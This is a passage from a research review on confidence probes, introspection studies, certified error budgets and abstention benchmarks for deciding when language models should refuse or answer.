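|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability of the answer | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Spoken, in words | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
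| Spoken, as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

Spoken confidence usually predicted whether the model would refuse better than it predicted whether the answer was right. But this gap can arise even if spoken confidence is only a rough estimate of correctness. For example, if a model refuses whenever its spoken confidence is below 60%, that confidence predicts refusal perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness.

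Kumaran therefore removed the part of spoken confidence that the calibrated probability could explain. For confidence expressed in words, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of 0.49. If the remainder contained further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. Spoken confidence thus seems to include a willingness to commit that is separate from the chance of being right. This argument assumes that the calibrated probability captures nearly all the available evidence about correctness.

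The assumption is weaker for models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran tested four of them and found a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But Kumaran could compare the model's stated confidence with the answer's probability in seven combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them.

The willingness to commit could also be predicted from the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B immediately after it answered, before any prompt mentioned refusing. A linear probe predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. The directions for the decision and for correctness were almost orthogonal.

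Some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is expected because the network produces the decision. More surprisingly, the hidden states fell into two distinct groups along the decision direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld.

The steering test used two directions, one derived from spoken confidence and one from calibrated probability. Kumaran removed the part they shared to see whether each had its own effect. Steering Gemma 4 towards low spoken confidence increased refusals. Steering it towards high spoken confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely refused anyway. Steering along the calibrated probability direction also changed refusals. The test used only 200 questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

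A probe trained to predict whether a model stands by its answer could reach an AUROC above 0.9 while mostly reproducing decisions the model already makes. To catch wrong answers the model would stand by, the probe needs training labels for whether each answer was correct.

### Recognising a name

A model can also refuse without assessing a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that produces a "can't answer" response by default. When the model recognises a name, internal features for known entities suppress this response and the model answers; otherwise the default stays in place.

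This circuit could misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. For example, a scientist's name may appear often in the training text while their school is never mentioned. Recognising the scientist would switch off the refusal, and the model might then give a plausible school.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 and tested their effects. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the last token of each name into features, and scored each feature:

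separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features that detect unknown names. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types and chose the highest-ranked. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. The best features were in the middle layers.

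Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question, while strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown without steering, but made up an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature.

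The steering was about twice the size of the hidden state, compared with at most 6% of its size in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Steering that strong could cause refusals by disrupting the model in other ways. However, Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that the model could no longer add to its hidden state along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This makes it more likely that the model normally uses this direction when it refuses. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

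The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they found affected refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing recognition signal. The unknown-name feature also reduces the attention that later layers use to retrieve facts about the name.

But a model can recognise a name without having the right fact. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a case in which the model, working in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering worked even though the stored fact was wrong. A circuit based on familiarity would help explain the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because such a circuit wouldn't stop an answer about a familiar name.

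### What would count as introspection

These experiments show that internal states can control refusal, but not that a model can recognise and report those states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so changing the state would change the description.
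- **Internality:** the influence runs through the network's internal activity. A model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. If stimulating the network merely makes the word "love" more likely, the sentence "I am thinking about love" is not enough.

Lindsey tested Claude models with concept injection. To obtain a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when it was asked to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's hidden states during a different conversation. The prompt explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked the model whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and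 also identify the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The vectors didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the successes. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

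In a second test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgment therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as on whether the word fitted the conversation.

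Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and that the ability is unreliable.

### Detecting a change or detecting something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense has two requirements. One is privileged access, which means the report must not be predictable from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means the model must represent its own internal representations and use the result to produce the report.

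Everything a model writes depends on its hidden states, including its classification of a film review as positive, so that dependence can't be enough to make a model's report about itself introspective. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state is unusually large. The printed report could be accurate and would depend on the hidden state, but producing it would involve no self-monitoring.

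Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. In one experiment, classifiers that used only the input's token embeddings did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In another experiment, the labels recorded how strongly a model held to a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it. For Gemma 3 27B, a classifier that used only the names involved was right 57% of the time, while the model was right 48% of the time. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't require privileged access.

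Detecting an injected concept requires information from the hidden states, because the text is the same whether or not researchers alter them. But a model could pass the test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that its internal state has changed. To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its internal activity unaltered.

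Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. Singh and colleagues then gave them a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These results are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual, but they don't show that models can't introspect. Singh and colleagues also could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used.

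*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they received a score based on a feature of their hidden states, such as how positive the sentence seemed, and they had to raise the score without knowing how it was calculated. Because the sentence never changed, they could do this only by changing their internal activity. The sentiment feature rose even when the scores were random. Some differences between the feedback conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

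### Evidence from inside the network

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tried to answer some of these objections by examining how a model produces its report. They showed models ten numbered words and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the number of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't base its answer on text it had already generated.

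The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words. The last column gives the accuracy after injecting a random direction of the same size, measured with ordinary digit labels.

| Model | Correct position | Correct "none" | Correct position, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 0% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The models reported a position no more often when random directions were injected than when nothing was, so they were not responding to just any large disturbance. The accuracies for real concepts are somewhat inflated, though, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

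Zou and colleagues then traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention step. "Gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When they combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the model reported the position of the router activity's injection in about 40% of trials and that of the gate activity's injection in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal activity suppressed reports even when the router heads still supplied a position.

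Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be part of introspection if the anomaly is internal and the model doesn't translate it directly into an answer. They see the separate gate as evidence of a step between detection and answer. But an alarm connected to a device that locates the fault would have a similar separation without representing its own state. The study provides the requested mechanism but doesn't settle whether it is second-order.

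They also injected very early, after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen. Such a change may affect the later layers in much the same way as a strange input. Zou and colleagues checked for this by replacing one of the listed words with another, and the models rarely identified the replacement. But an ordinary word is hardly unusual in a list of words, so this control is weaker than Singh and colleagues' misleading prompt.

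*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines a model's reports about preferences it had learned. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained a small set of extra weights on Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had hidden preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price. Training included only the choices, but they later asked the model to state how much each attribute had counted.

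Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its stated preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become able to report what drove its choices without any training on such reports.

They then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each model, they measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the others choosing relied most on layer 49.

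This supports Lindsey's grounding criterion, since accurate reports shared more of their internal causes with the choices they described. It doesn't establish second-order computation, because one stored preference could produce both the choice and the report. The scores of the two groups also overlap too much for the test to reliably identify which group a single model belongs to. Neither this study nor the one by Zou and colleagues tested models' reports of their confidence in factual answers.

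### What access means for a detector

A linear probe gives the engineers who run it access to a model's confidence. They choose the layer, provide the labels and read the score, much as a doctor can use a blood test to find low iron in someone who feels well. The probe doesn't give the model introspection, even if the score contains information that another model can't obtain, as it did for factual questions in the disagreement test.

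A write-back wrapper, such as daimon, adds a route for a reading of the model's hidden states to affect what the model writes. If changing the reading changes the refusal, the combined system meets the grounding criterion for that refusal. But developers trained the route, so its success can't show that the frozen model already had one. The wrapper also learned to produce the message "I'm not confident enough to answer", which may be accurate even if the model has no representation of its own uncertainty.

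Whether the model itself has access to its confidence matters little for deciding whether to refuse. A useful score has to rank right answers above wrong ones, whether the model or outside software reads it. An outside reading can work better. In Kumaran's tests of models without extended reasoning, the calibrated probability predicted correctness better than the models' own statements did. Outside software also applies a threshold exactly, whereas GPT-4o often refused when its confidence was well above the stated threshold.

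The difference matters more when the right response isn't a refusal. A model that can use its uncertainty while writing could hedge one doubtful claim in a long answer, or ask for the dog's weight in the prednisone example. Software that has only a single score for the finished answer can withhold the answer or trigger another step, such as a search, but the score alone doesn't show what is missing.

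A model that already acts on its confidence will decline some questions without a detector. A test that counts those refusals as the detector's successes overstates the detector's benefit. The detector's own contribution comes from the questions the model would otherwise answer, including those where it would give a wrong answer and not retract it.

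## Whether the signal is reliable enough to decide refusals

An operator setting a detector's threshold wants to know in advance how many errors it will miss and how many correct answers it will block. Statistical methods can guarantee some of this, but only under conditions that often don't hold in practice. The operator must also decide which errors to count, because detecting wrong answers and detecting unanswerable questions require different signals.

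### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner sorted questions into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and questions with no proper answer. The questions came from SelfAware, with 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable for most models. The five models had 2 to 14 billion parameters and got 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

For each question, Wagner recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt and two measures of output confidence: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy at the first token. Wagner then trained the same kind of linear classifier on each source, once to predict whether the answer was right and once to predict whether the question was answerable. The table gives AUROC.

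| Source and task | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence: right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence: answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state: right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state: answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

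Output confidence was a fair predictor of whether an answer was right but a poor predictor of whether the question had an answer. The models were about as confident in their answers to unanswerable questions as in their wrong answers to answerable questions. The answerability score separated unanswerable questions from the rest almost perfectly, but it was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

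That second result could come from the training labels, which count a question as "answerable" whether the models got it right or wrong. Wagner therefore retrained the classifier without the questions the models got wrong. It still grouped those questions with the answerable ones, separating them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a classifier that only counted the words in each question reached 0.87. Another test, on Gemma 2 2B alone, compared questions about real countries with questions about invented ones. The probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 there, while output confidence scored 0.90, because the model's output was less confident for unfamiliar names. Output confidence can therefore detect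 some unanswerable questions, but it fails on those the model answers fluently.

### Real questions with false premises

CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions contain a false assumption. Wagner took 500 of these and 500 without one.

| Signal | AUROC, range over the five models |
|---|---|
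| Classifier on output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The drop from about 0.98 to between 0.69 and 0.78 suggests that much of the success on SelfAware came from that dataset's wording and topics. The remaining signal is moderate, but it still beats the word-count classifier, and a probe trained on SelfAware keeps most of it when tested on CREPE.

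Wagner also tried using the probe to correct false premises instead of refusing. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. Wagner then tested an instruction to point out false assumptions, adding it to every question, to a random 35% of questions, or to the 35% that the probe rated most suspect. Each model answered 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones.

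| Instruction added to | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The probe's 35% | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The instruction alone made the models challenge questions more often, but it did not make them much better at finding false premises. In reply to one sound question, a model wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. The probe helped somewhat to distinguish false premises from sound ones.

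For Llama, precision in the usual sense, the share of challenges that are justified, rose from 56% to 75%, although Wagner describes the gain as roughly tripling precision. With CREPE's natural mix, in which one question in four has a false premise, it would rise from about 30% to 50%, so half of the challenges would still be unjustified.

Even when a model is right to challenge a question, its objection can still be wrong. When every question included the instruction, an automatic check found a correct objection in 47% of Llama's replies to questions with false premises and 61% of Qwen's.

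### Certified error budgets

Wagner then combined the two signals into a refusal rule for SelfAware. The system answers only if the answerability score from the hidden states and the confidence score from the output both reach their thresholds. The rule has a separate budget for each kind of error:

- at most 15% of unanswerable questions may receive an answer;
- at most 50% of the model's wrong answers may get through.

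The aim is to keep as many right answers as possible within both budgets. A low error count on a few dozen questions could be luck, so Wagner certifies the rule in stages:

1. Train the scores and choose both thresholds on one part of the data.
2. Freeze them, and count the errors that get through on a second part, which played no role in choosing them.
3. Calculate how high the true error rates could plausibly be, given those counts. Issue a certificate if both upper bounds are within budget.
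4. Measure the rule's performance on a third part.

The bounds come from the binomial distribution. Suppose the system answers none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second part. If its true rate of answering such questions were p, the chance of this would be

(1 − p)^41

which falls to 5% when p is 7%. Wagner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7%. The exact binomial method, known as Clopper–Pearson, extends this reasoning to any number of errors. With each bound holding at 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

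The table shows the share of correct answers each rule kept on the third part of the data. A tick means the rule passed certification on both budgets.

| Rule | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 12% ✓ | 38% | 27% ✓ | 31% ✓ | 41% |
| Answerability threshold only | 50% | 12% | 55% ✓ | 44% ✓ | 35% ✓ |
| Both thresholds | 62% | 75% | 100% | 75% ✓ | 47% ✓ |
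| One score learned from both signals | 88% ✓ | 75% | 73% | 81% ✓ | 47% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the test contained only 16 right answers. Using two thresholds kept 12 of them (75%), a confidence threshold alone kept 5 (31%), and a single score combining both signals kept 13. These results support using both signals more than they support giving each its own threshold, although separate thresholds make it easier to see which kind of error is causing problems.

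The two-threshold rule passed on two of the five models. It failed on Qwen2.5-7B, even though it kept every right answer in the test, because 9 of 22 wrong answers got through during certification, which put the upper bound on that rate at 60%. On Qwen2.5-3B, one of 28 unanswerable questions got through, which put the bound at 16%, just over budget. The paper's tables show that both the two-threshold rule and the answerability threshold passed on the 14B model, although Wagner writes that only the two-threshold rule did.

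To test how much the results depended on the way the data was split, Wagner repeated the whole procedure 100 times for each of the four smaller models. Llama received a certificate in 68 of the repetitions, and the other three models in 18 to 32. Llama's average coverage of right answers was 59%, compared with 75% in the original run.

Certificates mostly held once issued. The measured rate of answering unanswerable questions never exceeded its budget, and the wrong-answer rate exceeded its budget for at most 1 in 18 certificates. Each repetition reshuffled the same 300 or so questions, so these results are good evidence that the statistics work, but they don't show whether certificates would hold for questions from other sources.

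The wrong-answer budget is also very loose. Suppose a model is asked 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions and gets 42 of the answerable ones right, as Llama did. Keeping 75% of the right answers leaves about 32. The budgets would also allow 29 wrong answers and 15 answers to unanswerable questions, so only 42% of the replies would be right. Llama did much better in certification, where 3 of 18 wrong answers and none of the unanswerable questions got through. At those rates, about 76% of replies would be right, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that rate.

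No model passed with a wrong-answer budget of 20% or 30%, partly because there was too little data. With 18 wrong answers in the certification part, a model can meet a 20% budget only if none get through, since even one puts the upper bound at 24%.

On CREPE, Wagner certified a single answerability threshold with a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises. Four of the five models passed, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the test. With the natural mix of questions, Llama's threshold would reduce the share of answered questions with false premises from 25% to about 9%, but it would refuse 79% of all questions. Any error limit can be met by refusing enough questions, as the daimon wrapper's results showed, so an error guarantee means little without the share of questions answered.

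### Conformal abstention

A related method sets the threshold directly from a target error rate. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use errors on past cases to limit errors on new ones, without assuming anything about how the model works.

Like semantic entropy, their score measures agreement between repeated answers. The model itself judges how many of ten extra answers match its original one. The method would work the same way with another score, such as one from a probe on hidden states.

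The operator collects n questions with known answers and picks an acceptable error rate, α. If E is the number of wrong answers that score at or above a threshold, the method uses the lowest threshold for which

(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the model may give at most 9 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for an error on the next question.

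If the assumption below holds, the chance that the system gives a wrong answer to a new question is at most α. This bound is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe stricter versions that limit this risk but refuse more questions.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a 10% limit allows half of its answers to be wrong. Most users would rather have a limit on errors among the answers they see, but that is harder to guarantee because the simple proof needs an error measure that never rises with the threshold. Raising the threshold never adds wrong answers, but it can increase their share of the answers given if it removes a larger fraction of the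 right answers than of the wrong ones.

The guarantee still holds when the model makes confident errors, because the calibration set contains them too, but it can become useless. Suppose that for 12% of questions, the model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked. These answers get the highest possible agreement score, so any threshold that rejects them also rejects every other answer. A 10% limit on errors would force the system to refuse every question.

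In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept error rates within the limit on TriviaQA and on a set of reasoning questions with longer answers. On the longer answers, it refused less often than a method using the answer's probability. However, the guarantee depends on the answers being marked correctly. For the longer answers, the model itself compared each reply with the reference answer, and people who checked 100 of its judgements found 4 mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one.

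Conformal abstention's guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question could have come in any order with equal probability. In practice, the new question must come from the same source as the calibration set. Calibrating on trivia questions provides no guarantee for medical questions. Wagner's certificates also need new questions to resemble the old ones, although they allow for one kind of change that conformal abstention does not.

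### When the questions change

A hypothetical detector lets through 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows its results on 100 questions of which the model gets 60 right, and on 100 harder questions of which it gets only 20 right.

| | Model right on 60% | Model right on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 48 | 16 |
| Wrong answers shown | 8 | 16 |
| Coverage | 56% | 32% |
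| Selective accuracy | 86% | 50% |
| Wrong answers shown, as a share of all questions | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong answers shown, as a share of wrong answers | 20% | 20% |

The detector has the same AUROC on the harder questions, but half of the answers it lets through are now wrong. A conformal limit of 10% would hold only for the easier questions. A limit like Wagner's, stated as a share of the wrong answers, would hold for both sets but wouldn't show that selective accuracy had dropped to 50%.

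This detector passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4. Odds of 60 to 40 become 6 to 1, or 86% selective accuracy. On the harder questions, odds of 20 to 80 become 1 to 1, or 50%. To reach 86% there while still keeping 80% of the right answers, the detector would have to pass only about 3% of the wrong ones.

An operator can sometimes detect such a change without marking any new answers. If the detector still passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, coverage equals 20% plus 60% of the model's accuracy, so a fall in coverage to 32% implies that accuracy has fallen to 20%. The operator could then raise the threshold. But when detectors move to a new dataset, those two rates often change as well, sometimes until they are equal, and the operator can detect that only by marking new answers.

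### Tool calls

Refusal decisions matter more when the model takes actions than when it only answers. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to remove the file slash.txt, where a mistaken command could delete everything on the disk.

The detector MICE (model-internal confidence estimators) tests whether the model's tool call formed gradually across the layers or changed in the last few. It converts each layer's hidden states into text as if that layer were the last. A separate language model measures how similar each of these drafts is to the final call. A small classifier then combines the similarities with the probability the model assigned to the call.

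Subramani and colleagues scored the calls with the points system described earlier, and counted it as a refusal when no call was made. They used penalties of 1/9, 1 and 9 for a wrong call, which give thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. They trained MICE on 1,500 requests involving 50 tools and tested it on 750 others, with three Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

At the lowest penalty, MICE made little difference because making nearly every call was already close to the best policy. With a penalty of 1, the best version of MICE earned 0.07 to 0.10 points per request, while the model's own recalibrated probability stayed within about 0.03 of zero, the score for never acting. With a penalty of 9, MICE earned only 0.01 to 0.02 points, and the recalibrated probability earned nothing. Without recalibration, the probability lost between 0.3 and 1.5 points per request.

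MICE makes better decisions than output confidence alone, but the benefit is small when the penalty is high. The scores at the lowest penalty suggest that about 42% of Llama 3 8B's calls were right, so a perfect detector would score about 0.42 points per request. At the highest penalty, MICE scored 0.024.

The probability of the call was still the most useful single input, two to three times as important as any other in the Llama 3 8B version. Subramani and colleagues also found that when they left a tool out of MICE's training, MICE did no better on that tool than the recalibrated probability, although the recalibration used training examples for every tool.

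Some mistakes deserve a penalty far larger than 9 points. If a wrong deletion is 999 times as bad as a right one is good, the assistant should delete only when it is more than 99.9% sure. To show with 95% confidence that calls above some threshold go wrong less than once in 1,000 times, an operator would need about 3,000 such calls without an error. That is four times the size of the MICE test set, and most of the calls in that set would fall below the threshold.

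Newer and larger models also have trouble deciding when to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests AI agents in eight kinds of situations where they should not act. On the paper's paired tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average score, 59.5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%.

### How well current models decline on their own

AbstentionBench measures how often models decline to answer without a detector, using 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Its main metric is recall, which is how often a model declines or expresses doubt when a question deserves a refusal. In Kirichenko and colleagues' original tests, recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on one medical dataset. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and two models trained for step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from.

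*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models on one dataset from each of the benchmark's six categories. The table gives recall.

| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Unclear intent | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Subjective question | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Missing context | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
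| Facts changed since training | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The samples look small. The figures for subjective questions, for example, would fit a set of only 14 questions. An automated judge classified which responses counted as declining, and in Kirichenko and colleagues' check it agreed with people 88% of the time. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The low scores for changed facts may be misleading, because a newer model may have been trained on the new answer. Gemini 3 declined least often on this dataset but had the highest accuracy. False premises and missing context are clearer weaknesses, because newer training data doesn't make such questions answerable.

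When a question lacks necessary context, models often detect the gap but answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the initial rate. Reasoning models tend to mention that the rate is missing, make one up and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified a missing premise, the model still answered more than 40% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline.

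In such cases, a simple instruction helps considerably. Li and Gu told Qwen3-4B to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. Across seven sets of questions in mathematics, history and science, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 47% to 75%, with almost no loss on answerable ones. They then used only the payphone question to train the model to behave the same way without the instruction. The share rose to 86%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%.

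By contrast, instructing models to look for false premises on CREPE made them object to sound questions as well. The likely reason for the difference is that reading the question is enough to spot a missing number, but recognising a false premise takes knowledge of the subject. A detector can help more when reading isn't enough to find the fault, but it is also less accurate in those cases.

OpenAI's 2025 safety report on GPT-5 describes giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. GPT-5's recall on AbstentionBench was 0.53, up from 0.44 for the earlier model o3. The improvement came from training, which changes the weights, and GPT-5 still failed to refuse nearly half of the questions it should have refused.

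A model can decline more often without declining at the right times. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on 194 multiple-choice questions written from research on the Arctic. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain.

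Abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra when the right answer was present. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases, 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones. Astra's decision to abstain would have an AUROC of about 0.56 as a test of whether the right answer was missing.

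Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is available, which is harsh on a model that abstains because it can't answer. The small change between the two versions is more informative, because it suggests that the models mostly abstained when a question was hard and seldom detected that every option was wrong. Wagner's distinction between correctness and answerability may therefore matter for the strongest current models too, although only their developers can read the hidden states to check.

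### Which uses the evidence supports

Ranking answers is the safest use of the signal. AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are right, so a change in the model's accuracy alone doesn't make the ranking worse. Suppose the invented detector sends the answers it blocks to a human reviewer. When the model is right on 60% of questions, 73% of the blocked answers are wrong, compared with 40% of all answers. When it is right on 20%, 94% of the blocked answers are wrong, compared with 80% of all answers. In both cases, the reviewer finds errors faster than by checking answers at random.

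It is also reasonable to use the detector to decide when to retrieve documents or escalate to a stronger model or a person. BEATRICE's correction of the *Moonstone* answer is an example. If the detector wrongly flags a right answer, the result is usually an unnecessary search or second opinion, whereas a refusal would lose the answer. These uses still miss errors that score above the threshold, including most of the errors the model makes consistently.

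Refusing on the score alone is defensible in a narrower setting, where the questions are of one kind, mistakes do only moderate harm, and the operator has a few hundred recently marked answers to questions from the same users and keeps marking more. The operator can then measure coverage and selective accuracy and set the threshold from those measurements. A detector of correctness should not also decide whether questions are answerable unless the operator has tested it on unanswerable ones.

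The evidence doesn't support using a fixed threshold as the only safeguard in a general-purpose chatbot, where the mix of questions is unknown and keeps changing. It also doesn't support promising that, say, 90% of the answers shown will be right, because none of these certificates limits the error rate among the answers shown. For an action that can't be undone, such as deleting files, a low score is a good reason to ask the user for confirmation, but a high score is not a good reason to skip it.
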